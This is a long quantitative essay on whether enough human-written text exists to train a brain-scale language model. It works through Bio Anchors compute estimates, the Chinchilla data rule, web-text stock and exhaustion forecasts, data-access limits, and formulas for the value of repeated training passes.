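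The ten years in the last row show how far away the requirement is at a constant growth rate, and are not a forecast. The growth of 3.6 times a year combines cheaper computation with higher spending and longer training runs. According to Epoch AI's account of Bio Anchors, Cotra assumes that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and that nobody spends more than 1 percent of the largest economy's annual output on one training run. At that rate, computation would become 16 times cheaper in ten years, and higher spending and longer runs would have to supply the remaining factor of 15,000.

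Cotra's spending limit gives a much later date. One percent of the US economy, which is about $30 trillion, is $300 billion. Buying 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP for that sum would require a price of 4 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar. In 2020 Cotra put the figure at around 10^17, and called even that optimistic. Closing this gap of a factor of 4,000 would take twelve halvings of the price, or thirty years from 2020 at the rate she assumed. Prices could fall faster, but waiting a few years would not be enough to make computation on this scale affordable.

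### A sparse model with as many parameters

Sparsity would cut the computation sharply. A rough estimate posted online is for a sparse model with 250 trillion parameters, which is near the middle of the synapse estimates. The model uses one parameter in 32 for each token, so about 8 trillion are active.

The estimate then calculates a ratio of tokens to active parameters from three numbers. Meta found a ratio of 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A sparse model with one parameter in 32 active seems to need about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one. In Meta's results, the best ratio also rises by about half for every thousandfold increase in computation. Multiplying 40 by 6 and by 1.5 gives 360, which the estimate rounds to 350.

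For 8 trillion active parameters, this comes to about 2.7 × 10^15 tokens, nine times the stock of human text. The computation follows from the usual formula:

6 × (7.8 × 10^12) × (2.7 × 10^15) ≈ 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP

The original estimate was 2 × 10^29, but its parameter and token counts give the lower figure. The difference equals about four months of growth in computation.

A model with 10^15 parameters would have 31 trillion active ones. It would also take more computation to train, so if Meta's trend continues, the ratio should be higher, at about 460. The table shows the larger model with and without this adjustment:

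| Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^14 | 7.8 × 10^12 | 350 | 2.7 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| 10^15 | 3.1 × 10^13 | 350 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 2.1 × 10^30 |
| 10^15 | 3.1 × 10^13 | 460 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 2.7 × 10^30 |

The sparse model needs 45 to 60 times less computation than the dense model of 10^15 parameters, but at least half as many tokens. Its token requirement stays high because 350 tokens per active parameter is still 11 tokens per total parameter when one in 32 parameters is active.

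Part of this comes from mixing two baselines. The sparse estimate starts from Meta's 40 tokens per parameter, and the dense figure from Chinchilla's 20. Starting both at 20 and leaving out Meta's upward trend lowers the sparse model's requirement to 120 tokens per active parameter, or about 3.8 × 10^15 tokens in total. That is a fifth of the dense requirement and still more than twelve times the stock. The sixfold penalty for sparsity is the least certain part of the calculation, because it comes from models far smaller than this one and nobody has checked whether it holds at brain scale.

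### How Bio Anchors arrives at its model size

Cotra bases her model's size on the brain's computation rather than its synapse count, and her figure for that computation draws on Carlsmith's work. He multiplies the number of synapses by how often a signal passes through each (0.1 to 1 times a second, by his estimate) and by the number of operations needed to reproduce the signal's effect. After allowing for learning and for the computation that determines when neurons fire, he finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible and thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough. Cotra uses 10^16, ten times higher, to allow for neural networks of 2020 being less efficient than brains.

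She expresses this as FLOP per subjective second, the computation a model performs while processing as much material as a person would in one second. For a language model, a subjective second is three or four words of text, according to Epoch AI. A model that processes text a thousand times faster than a person goes through a thousand subjective seconds in each real second.

Cotra converts computation to parameters by estimating how many operations each parameter performs per subjective second. In ordinary neural networks, a parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations each time the network runs. She expects a model working at human speed to run 0.1 to 10 times a second, because people speak about 2.5 words a second and react within about a quarter of a second, and a synapse carries a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second,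 so a model performing 10^16 operations per second could have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra settles on about 30 operations, which leads to her central figure of 3 × 10^14 parameters. She leans towards more operations per parameter because researchers would want a smaller model, which needs less data.

Cotra's result is close to the brain's synapse count, but the match does not independently confirm her result. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation already uses the number of synapses, and Cotra's estimate of how often the model runs relies partly on how often synapses carry signals.

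She also notes that the ratio of computation to parameters is typical of current designs but not fixed. The chess computer Deep Blue performed a great deal of computation with very few learned parameters. By contrast, a sparse model with one parameter in 32 active performs about 0.06 operations per parameter on each run, far below Cotra's range, so a model this sparse would have many more parameters if it matched the brain's computation.

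### Data points that are not tokens

For the amount of data, Cotra uses a formula in which P is the number of parameters:

data points = 1,700 × P^0.8

For a model with 10^15 parameters, Bio Anchors gives 1.7 × 10^15 data points, about a twelfth of the 2 × 10^16 tokens given by the Chinchilla rule. The two figures are comparable only if each data point is one token, which is often not the case in Bio Anchors.

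A data point in her framework is however much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. She calls this length of experience the effective horizon. For a model that predicts text, a single token is often enough, since the next token shows at once whether the guess was good. For a model that has to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person, she assumes an hour of play. Training computation is then:

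FLOP per subjective second × seconds per horizon × number of data points

For the video game player, Cotra assumes a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives about 6.5 × 10^10 data points, each 3,600 seconds long, or more than seven million years of play. The total compute is roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Her largest uncertainty is how long the horizon should be for transformative AI. She suspects that such a model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that evolution tuned this ability over generations lasting months or years. If training has to select for the same ability, each data point could also be months or years long. She also sees ways around this. For example, a person can judge immediately whether a step is likely to pay off later, as adults do when they praise a child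 for doing homework. Epoch AI lists her central estimates as about 10^32 FLOP for horizons of seconds to minutes, 3 × 10^34 for horizons up to about 12 days, and 10^37 for horizons up to about 30 years.

The first of these is close to the 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP for a dense model of 10^15 parameters, but mostly by coincidence. Cotra's model is smaller and trains on fewer data points, but uses much more computation for each.

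A long horizon can raise her data requirement from below the Chinchilla rule's figure to far above it. At three or four words a second, an hour of reading is about 16,000 tokens. If each of the 1.7 × 10^15 data points took an hour, the model would need experience equivalent to 2.7 × 10^19 tokens, more than a thousand times the Chinchilla figure.

### What the Chinchilla result did to the forecast

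The 2022 finding that training text should grow in proportion to model size contradicted Cotra's exponent of 0.8. A model 100,000 times larger needs 10,000 times the data with that exponent, but 100,000 times with an exponent of one. Jacob Hilton made this point in a discussion under a post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. He concluded that a transformative model of that relative size would take ten times the computation Cotra had estimated. He thought this would delay the forecast by something like a few years, to the extent that one trusts the part of it based on neural networks.

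A fuller recalculation gave a larger change. It appears in the comments under *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, a post comparing Google's language model PaLM with earlier trends. The post's author, Lukas Finnveden, had built his own copy of the neural network part of Bio Anchors, and changed two of its inputs:

| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.8, give or take 0.2 | 1, give or take 0.1 |
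| Median data points for a model of 10^12 parameters | 10^11.2, or about 160 billion | 21.2 trillion |

The median computation rose by about 2.5 powers of ten, or about 300-fold. The 5th percentile of the forecast rose by about 2 powers of ten and the 95th by about 3.5. Extended to 10^15 parameters, the old inputs give 4 × 10^13 data points, 500 times fewer than the Chinchilla rule requires.

Hilton's factor of ten is smaller than Finnveden's factor of 300 because Hilton changed only the exponent, while Finnveden also changed the starting point. At Cotra's central size of 3 × 10^14 parameters, the new exponent raises Finnveden's data requirement threefold, and the new starting point at 10^12 parameters raises it by a factor of more than 130.

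That starting point is doubtful. Cotra's printed formula gives 6.8 trillion data points for a model of 10^12 parameters, about 40 times more than the 160 billion in Finnveden's copy. For a model the size of GPT-3, the printed formula gives 1.7 trillion data points and Finnveden's old inputs give about 40 billion. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens, which is too far from both figures to settle which better describes practice in 2020. Her printed formula is still the natural starting point for measuring how far the Chinchilla result moved Cotra's own estimate. From there, the Chinchilla rule raises the data requirement for 3 × 10^14 parameters about tenfold, in line with Hilton.

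Cotra's forecast had also partly allowed for such a result. nostalgebraist found that its assumptions covered a broad range of exponents, with substantial probability on values of one or more, so the result mattered less than it had first seemed. In Finnveden's copy of the forecast, the old settings gave about a one-in-six chance of an exponent above one.

### Why better training pushed the forecast back

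Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, pointed out to Hilton that it is odd for a discovery that makes training more efficient to postpone advanced AI. He argued that if developers had been training inefficiently, they could now reach any given level of performance with less computation, so timelines should get shorter.

nostalgebraist agreed about actual timelines, except insofar as finding enough data became a practical problem. Bio Anchors moves the other way because it fixes the number of parameters in advance. The forecast date is the year when somebody can afford to train this "sufficiently expensive model", and it takes no account of how much better the model would be after training on more text. Hilton thought the gain in efficiency was real but worth much less than several years of progress beyond what people already expected.

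Commenters under Finnveden's post tried to compare the sizes of the two effects. One extended lines on the Chinchilla paper's charts by eye and guessed that performance requiring 10^27 FLOP under the older scaling law would require only 10^25 under the new one. Combined with Finnveden's increase of 2.5 powers of ten, this would put the two forecasting methods more than four powers of ten further apart than before. Finnveden didn't trust the figure. His own extrapolations had already assumed that data would have to grow faster at large scale, and the two papers measured loss on different text with different tokenizers, so their curves could not be compared directly.

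In *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden redrew his earlier charts using the Chinchilla scaling law, which moved PaLM back by about half an order of magnitude in compute. By that estimate, Google could have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute by training a smaller model on more text.

The same distinction affects the 240,000-fold gap in training compute between today's largest estimated run and a dense model of 10^15 parameters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also gives Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as productive every year. Combined with growth in computation itself, this gives a 10.7-fold increase per year, which would cover a factor of 240,000 in a little over five years instead of nearly ten. But the shorter time is for matching the performance of a brain-scale model trained with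 today's methods, and developers could do that with a smaller model. Training a model with 10^15 parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would still take 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP.

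## How much human-written text exists and when it runs out

The computing power available for training grows several-fold a year, but the text on the public web grows by only 0 to 10 percent, so waiting does little to close the gap in text. Villalobos and colleagues published their study in 2022 and heavily revised it in 2024. They calculated the effective stock of 3 × 10^14 tokens in a few steps that are simple enough to redo by hand.

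### Counting the indexed web

The indexed web is the part of the web that search engines can find. Outsiders can estimate the size of Google's index because Google reports roughly how many results it has for any word. If a word appears on one page in a hundred in a representative sample, and Google reports a billion results for it, the index should hold about 100 billion pages. Villalobos and colleagues made this estimate for each of 100 words, from very common to rare, using a large cleaned collection of web pages called RefinedWeb as their sample. The estimates varied a great deal from word to word. The median was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

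The estimate is based on result counts from Google's interface for programmers. Google's ordinary website returns about half as many results for the same searches, so using those counts would roughly halve the estimate.

For the amount of text on a page, they turned to Common Crawl, an open archive of scraped web pages. The average page held about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, and they settled on 7,000. A byte stores one letter of English, and a token takes about four bytes, so the sum is:

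250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is 510 trillion tokens, about a sixth higher than the product of the central values. Villalobos and colleagues drew each input at random from its range many times and took the median of the results. Some of the ranges are lopsided, which probably explains the difference. For example, a token might take as few as two bytes, which would double the stock, or as many as five, which would cut it by only a fifth. The 95 percent interval for the stock runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens, mostly because the number of pages is uncertain.

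Language is another source of error. About 45 percent of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one survey puts the English share of the whole web at 20 percent. If the survey is right, Common Crawl and perhaps Google miss a lot of text in other languages, and the true total could be 2.25 times the estimate.

The growth rate is a guess too. By this method, Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, even though the number of internet users has kept rising. Studies find that 2 to 16 percent of links break each year, so old pages may be disappearing about as fast as new ones appear. Google may also hold its index at a fixed size and drop the least useful pages. Villalobos and colleagues settled on growth of 0 to 10 percent a year.

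### A smaller count and a larger one

Common Crawl, a web archive that anyone can download, has pages from about 75 billion different addresses. At 7,000 bytes a page and four bytes a token, that comes to 131 trillion tokens, almost exactly the published median of 130 trillion (100 trillion to 260 trillion).

Epoch AI elsewhere describes Common Crawl as holding hundreds of trillions of words. This larger figure probably counts repeated copies, since Common Crawl revisits many addresses. Its crawls together hold more than 250 billion pages.

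The highest estimate, 3,100 trillion tokens (95 percent interval 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion), is based on the number of internet users instead of the number of web pages. Villalobos and colleagues used statistics from the big platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They assumed that the average user has always written at the same rate, scaled the figure to the number of users in each year, and added up the years. The total covers the whole web, including platforms that search engines can't index, so it is an upper bound on the indexed web. Assuming a constant rate makes the sum possible, but how much people write online differs between countries and has changed over time.

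### From raw text to usable text

All three figures are raw stocks, and a lot of web text is useless for training. There is no standard measure of quality. Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another if a model trained on it performs better, at a similar size.

Villalobos and colleagues conclude from two experiments by other groups that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much harm to performance. Penedo and colleagues, who built RefinedWeb, showed that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than hand-picked collections of books and articles. Marion and colleagues got their best results after throwing away 90 percent of their original web data. Adding the weaker text back did no better than repeating the best tenth, so a developer who is short of text can't gain much by loosening the filter. The range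 seems to rest mainly on Marion's result, because Villalobos and colleagues report that Penedo's filtering removed only around 30 percent of the data, which would leave around 70 percent.

The last step is to account for training on the same text more than once. Experiments suggest that repeating a dataset can be worth as much as having 3 to 15 times more text, but reaching the top of that range would take a very large number of passes and waste a great deal of computing. Villalobos and colleagues cap the gain at five, and their summary gives a range of two to five.

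A middle value for the filter is 20 percent, twice the lower limit and half the upper one. A middle value for repetition is between three and four:

510 trillion × 0.2 ≈ 100 trillion tokens of different usable text

100 trillion × 3 to 4 ≈ 300 trillion to 400 trillion tokens of effective stock

The published estimate of the stock of human-written text is around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about a third of that is distinct text, and the rest comes from counting repeated training on the same text. The estimate therefore already includes most of what a developer could gain by repeating data to close the shortfall.

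### What the stock could train

The effective stock is a 67th of what a model with 10^15 parameters would need. At 20 tokens per parameter, it supports a much smaller model:

3 × 10^14 tokens ÷ 20 = 1.5 × 10^13 parameters

That is enough text for a compute-optimal model of 15 trillion parameters, with an interval of 5 trillion to 50 trillion. The central figure falls within the lowest estimate of the brain's effective size, 10 trillion to 30 trillion parameters. Even the top of the interval is only half of 10^14, the low end of the usual range for the brain's synapse count. Training the 15-trillion-parameter model would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 50 times the computation of the largest known run, so training runs would have to grow much larger before text limits a dense model.

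A developer could also train the brain-scale model on too little text. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of the result, although these sizes are far outside the range of the experiments behind it:

| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Predicted loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^14 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 0.023 |
| 10^15 | 3 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^30 | 0.013 |
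| 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 0.005 |

Going from the first row to the second takes 67 times as much computation. With unlimited text, about 20 times as much would give the same improvement. Villalobos and colleagues found in a similar calculation that enlarging the model on a fixed stock of text can match at most about two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, and that this takes two to three orders of magnitude more computation. Beyond that, extra parameters achieve almost nothing because they don't reduce the data penalty.

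New writing doesn't come fast enough to help. At 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens a year, people would need 40 to 111 years to upload 2 × 10^16 tokens. If only a fifth of the text passed the quality filter, they would need 200 to 560 years, though counting repeated training on the same text would shorten that.

Paying people to write is also infeasible at this scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. To reach 2 × 10^16 tokens in one year, a developer would have to employ about 2.3 billion people writing at that rate.

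### Closed platforms and private messages

Much of what people write is never indexed by search engines. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text is on closed platforms by calculating the amount on four social networks and dividing each figure by that network's share of web traffic. For example, if a platform with 1 percent of the traffic holds 10 trillion tokens, all platforms together should hold about 1,000 trillion.

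| Platform | Tokens held | Share of traffic | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 trillion | 3.6% | 3,000 trillion |
| Instagram | 8 trillion | 1.5% | 580 trillion |
| Twitter | 17 trillion | 1.3% | 1,370 trillion |
| Reddit | 0.6 trillion | 0.44% | 140 trillion |

The four answers differ by a factor of 20, and their geometric mean is 760 trillion. The arithmetic behind them is also loose. The study used Reddit, which is public, as a check, but the daily posts and comments it lists for the site would produce about 5 billion tokens a year, not the 75 billion it states. Villalobos and colleagues claim only that the table is right to within an order of magnitude.

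Private messages may hold even more. In 2020 Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day. A study of WhatsApp found an average of 5.66 words per message, which Villalobos and colleagues convert to 4.5 tokens, giving 165 trillion tokens a year and a stock of over 1,000 trillion. But they multiply by 0.8 words per token when they should divide. Dividing gives about seven tokens per message, so the yearly figure should be nearer 260 trillion, and the stock should be larger by the same proportion. Email might add another 625 trillion tokens a year, if one email in ten is unique and has about 50 words.

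Together, the indexed web, closed platforms and messages could reach 3,000 trillion tokens before filtering. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding the closed platforms and messages would delay running out of text by about a year and a half. If developers could use the same share of this text as of the web, and gained as much from repeating it, the effective stock would be around 1,900 trillion tokens, about a tenth of what the brain-scale model would need. Even if developers used every token unfiltered and counted each one five times, they would have only three quarters of the requirement.

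In practice they would get much less. People sent these messages without expecting anyone to train a model on them, and a model can repeat parts of its training data to strangers. Villalobos and colleagues call such training a grave violation of privacy and expect it to face legal challenges. They also expect social media text to be of clearly lower quality than web pages, and competing companies hold it, so no single developer could collect all of it. Meta comes closest, since it owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but it cannot read the largest part of this reserve, because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them.

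### How the exhaustion forecast works

To forecast when human-written text will run out, Villalobos and colleagues compare the stock with the growth of training datasets. They project that growth in two ways and give both equal weight.

The simpler projection assumes that datasets keep growing at their past rate. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, dataset size grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.9 to 3. The largest datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens. Four years of growth at the same rate would make them 33 times larger, or 330 trillion tokens in 2028, which is about the size of the effective stock.

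The other projection starts from computing power. If developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, then N is D/20, and putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20. Solving for the number of tokens:

D = √(20C/6)

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for which the formula gives 41 trillion tokens. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Tokens grow with the square root of compute, so they would increase 2.2 times a year, close to the historical trend. Villalobos and colleagues expect the compute-based projection to slow after about 2030, because chips, electricity and money will limit how fast training runs can grow.

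The combined forecast for when the stock of text runs out has a median of 2028 and an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. Overtraining would bring the date forward. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter with the same computation, the model shrinks and the text grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. That is nearly a year's growth in training text, so the median moves to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would take ten times as much text, and the stock would have run out in 2025.

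The 2022 version, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?*, gave much earlier dates. It projected that high-quality text would run out in 2024 and low-quality text in 2032 or 2040, depending on the projection method. High-quality text then meant a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, about 10 trillion tokens in all. Datasets reached that size by 2024, and training continued. By then, researchers had found that filtered web pages could replace curated text and that models could usefully train on the same text more than once.

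The forecasters got demand about right but underestimated supply by a factor of 30. The supply estimate has less room for another increase of that size. Even if every token on the indexed web were usable, the effective stock would rise about fivefold, and the brain-scale model would still need 13 times that much.

### When the trend would reach a brain-scale dataset

The dates often quoted for when AI runs out of data, from 2026 to 2032, mark when an ordinary large training run would use as much text as exists, even if the model were smaller than a brain. A brain-scale run would need far more text than is available on any of those dates.

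The table extends the same trend to show when developers would want that much. It starts from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and uses three growth rates: the low end of the forecast's range, the forecast's central value, and the 3.7 times a year that Epoch AI gives for language datasets on its trends page.

| Dataset | Years at 1.9 times a year | Years at 2.4 times a year | Years at 3.7 times a year |
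|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^14 tokens (effective stock) | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 2 × 10^15 (10^14 parameters) | 8.5 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 × 10^15 (2.5 × 10^14 parameters) | 10.0 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| 2 × 10^16 (10^15 parameters) | 12.2 | 8.7 | 5.8 |

At the central rate, datasets would reach 2 × 10^16 tokens around 2033, nearly five years after they had used up the stock of text. The compute-based projection gives a similar date if growth in computing power doesn't slow, since a run of 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP is about eight years of fivefold annual growth beyond Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Villalobos and colleagues expect slower growth after 2030, which would make the date later. Even if the stock of text grew 10 percent a year, it would little more than double between 2024 and 2033.

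### The forecast against 2025 and 2026

Dataset sizes followed the forecast closely for a year after it appeared. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and a year later Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many. Meta's Llama 4, also from April 2025, used 30 trillion, including images and video.

The training sets reported in 2026 are smaller than either growth trend predicts. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, growth of 2.4-fold a year would give 58 trillion in 2026, and growth of 3.7-fold a year would give 137 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models. Two reports from South Korean developers give lower figures, with 12.5 trillion in *Motif 3* (2026) and about 8.2 trillion in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Motif's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so other tokenizers would split the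 same text into more than 15 trillion tokens.

These developers don't seem to have stopped because the text ran out. A.X K2 used 6.4 trillion of a planned 8 trillion tokens in the first and longest stage of training. DeepSeek's collection has more than 32 trillion tokens, so training on 33 trillion took roughly one pass, with little of the repetition that the effective stock allows for. Training both models also took far less computation than the largest runs. The larger DeepSeek model, with 49 billion active parameters, took about 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula, a fiftieth of the figure for Grok 4.

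The companies with the most computing power mostly keep their dataset sizes secret, so the flat line may describe only developers who publish. Epoch AI lists one possible exception, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, at 150 trillion tokens, which would be half the effective stock. That number appears to be derived from an estimate of the training compute, since dividing Epoch AI's compute figure by six times the model's 5.1 billion active parameters gives about 160 trillion. If so, any error in the compute estimate would produce a proportional error in the token count, and I would not treat the figure as evidence that anyone has collected that much text.

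Even the published datasets are large compared with the supply of distinct text. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, some of them machine-written, equal about a third of the 100 trillion tokens of usable text on the indexed web. If datasets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would have reached that total in about another year, and further growth would have had to come from repetition or other kinds of data.

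A growing share of new web pages contains machine-written text, which Villalobos and colleagues left out of their estimate. DeepSeek now filters out pages that look generated in bulk or from templates, because models trained on too much machine-written text can deteriorate. As machine-written pages spread, the human-written part of the web will grow more slowly than the whole, and developers will have to do more work to find it.

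### Access to the text

The stock includes text on public pages even if the owners don't allow developers to use it, and many owners have started to refuse. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the automated crawlers it wants to keep out, although the file doesn't block them. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from, audited 14,000 web domains. It found that in a single year, robots.txt files had restricted about 5 percent of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection taken from Common Crawl. The share was 28 percent among C4's most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4.

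If the same 45 percent were missing from the whole effective stock, about 165 trillion tokens would remain, and the shortfall for the brain-scale model would rise from a factor of 67 to 121. This change is smaller than the uncertainty in the number of web pages. Losing well-maintained sites may hurt more than losing the same number of tokens from other sites, since their text is the kind that passes a quality filter.

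Court rulings have so far affected how developers obtain text more than how much of it they can use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California decided cases about training on books without permission. One held that Anthropic's training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, around $3,000 a book. The other ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their work, but suggested that authors with better evidence could win. Even a complete victory for developers would add little for a brain-scale model, since all the books Google counted hold less than a six-hundredth of the text it would need.

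Licences mostly secure access to text that the estimate already counts. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its posts and comments. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all of Reddit contains about 600 billion tokens, so reaching 2 × 10^16 tokens would take more than 33,000 archives of that size.

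## What repeated training on the same text can add

A developer who has trained on all the good text available can train on it again. A second pass takes as much computation as the first but improves the model less, because the model has already learned some of what the text contains. Researchers have fitted several formulas to this decline. For a model with 10^15 parameters and 10^14 tokens of distinct text, their estimates of the gain over a single pass range from almost none to sixteenfold or more.

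### Four passes at little cost

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 400 training runs, using models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens per run. It first appeared in 2023, and most later work on the subject tests its formula.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" compares two models with 8.7 billion parameters each. One was trained on 178 billion unique tokens, and the other on a quarter of that text, repeated four times. The second model's loss on unseen text was only 0.5 percent higher. Up to about four passes, repeated text was nearly as good as new text. After that the returns fell quickly, and by about 40 passes further repetition was almost worthless.

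To describe this, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla loss formula but replaced the number of tokens with an effective number, D′. This is the amount of fresh text that would have improved the model as much. They assumed that a token loses a fixed share of its value each time the model trains on it again, and the share came out at about 6 percent. Adding up the shrinking contributions gives:

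D′ = U × [1 + M × (1 − e^(−R/M))]

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of extra passes, so four passes means R = 3. M, a fitted constant equal to 15.39, is the most that repetition can add, as a multiple of the original text. When R is small, the bracket is close to 1 + R, so each extra pass counts almost in full. As R grows very large, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ levels off at (1 + M)U, or about 16.4 times the original text.

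For four passes, e^(−3/15.39) is 0.823, so:

D′ = U × [1 + 15.39 × 0.177] ≈ 3.73 × U

The table applies the formula to 10^14 tokens, roughly the amount of unique usable text on the indexed web. The last column compares the result with the 2 × 10^16 tokens a brain-scale model would require.

| Passes | Worth, in passes over fresh text | Effective tokens | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10^14 | 200 times |
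| 4 | 3.7 | 3.7 × 10^14 | 54 times |
| 16 | 10.6 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 19 times |
| 40 | 15.2 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 13 times |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 12 times |

The effective stock of 3 × 10^14 tokens already includes credit for about three passes, so multiplying it by 16.4 would count those passes twice. The result, 4.9 × 10^15 tokens, would understate the shortfall as a factor of only four.

Repetition helps smaller models much more. A model with 10^14 parameters, the bottom of the synapse range, needs 2 × 10^15 tokens, and the ceiling on what repetition can add comes within about 20 percent of that. A model with 2 × 10^13 parameters, the lowest estimate of the brain's size, needs 4 × 10^14 tokens, which four or five passes would supply.

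Theectimated value of the constant M depends on which runs are used to fit it. Lovelace and colleagues got 23.8 when they fitted the same formula to the 2023 runs, including those of up to 64 passes, and 7.8 when they fitted it to their own runs. The ceiling for 10^14 tokens could therefore be from 9 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15, which leaves a model of 10^15 parameters short by a factor of 8 to 23. The fit that gave 7.8 is poor and explains only 58 percent of the variation among the runs with repeated text.

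### Parameters beyond what the text supports

Repetition is only half of the 2023 formula. A model with 10^15 parameters and 10^14 different tokens has ten parameters for every token, 200 times as many as the Chinchilla rule would give it. Muennighoff and colleagues expected most of the surplus to be wasted, and discounted it in the same way as repeated text:

N′ = N₀ × [1 + 5.31 × (1 − e^(−S/5.31))]

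N′ is the effective number of parameters and N₀ is the compute-optimal model size for the different text. S is the surplus, measured in multiples of N₀. Their loss formula has A = 521, B = 1,488 and both exponents at 0.353, which works out at 19.6 tokens per parameter. For 10^14 tokens, N₀ is therefore about 5 × 10^12. A model of 10^15 parameters is 200 times that size, so S is 199 and the exponential is practically zero:

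N′ = 5 × 10^12 × 6.31 ≈ 3.2 × 10^13

Only about 3 percent of the brain-scale model's parameters would be effective. A model with 10^14 parameters would already have 3.1 × 10^13 effective ones, so making it ten times larger would add almost none. With both discounts applied and unlimited passes over the data, the brain-scale model should reach about the same loss as a model a twentieth of its size, with 5 × 10^13 parameters, trained on 10^15 fresh tokens.

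This second discount has not held up. Lovelace and colleagues traced it to the constants in the underlying loss formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann's experiments instead of fitting them to their own. Hoffmann's and Muennighoff's groups both used text from C4 but prepared and tokenized it differently. The borrowed constants explain only 71 percent of the variation in loss among the 29 single-pass runs in the 2023 data, where repetition can't be the cause of the poor fit. Constants that Lovelace and colleagues refitted to those runs explain 99 percent.

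The refit also raised the constant for surplus parameters from 5.31 to 3,294, which nearly removes the discount. If N₀ stays at 5 × 10^12, about 97 percent of the brain-scale model's parameters count, up from 3 percent. The discount had mostly compensated for the wrong constants. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended using spare computing for more passes over the text with a smaller model, but under the refitted formula it is better to train a larger model with fewer passes.

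### Letting large models keep learning from fixed text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested what a developer could achieve with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens of web text. They used models of 300 million parameters for most comparisons and trained others from 150 million to 1.4 billion. The largest had seven parameters per token, which is close to the ratio for a brain-scale model trained on the web, though it was far smaller than such a model.

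The first experiments followed the usual recipe of more passes and more parameters, and both eventually made results worse. After enough passes, the loss on unseen text stopped falling and began to rise because the model was overfitting, which means memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. Larger models overfitted too. Even with the best number of passes for each size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

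The 2023 formula can't reproduce this, because under it another pass never makes the model worse. Kim and colleagues note that Muennighoff and colleagues knew about the problem and removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting. The sixteenfold ceiling is therefore based mostly on runs that had not yet overfitted.

The remedy was mostly a matter of one setting. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it up, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, a value that goes back to GPT-3. Kim and colleagues found that the best value rose with model size, from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest. With passes and learning rate tuned as well, larger models always did better:

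loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

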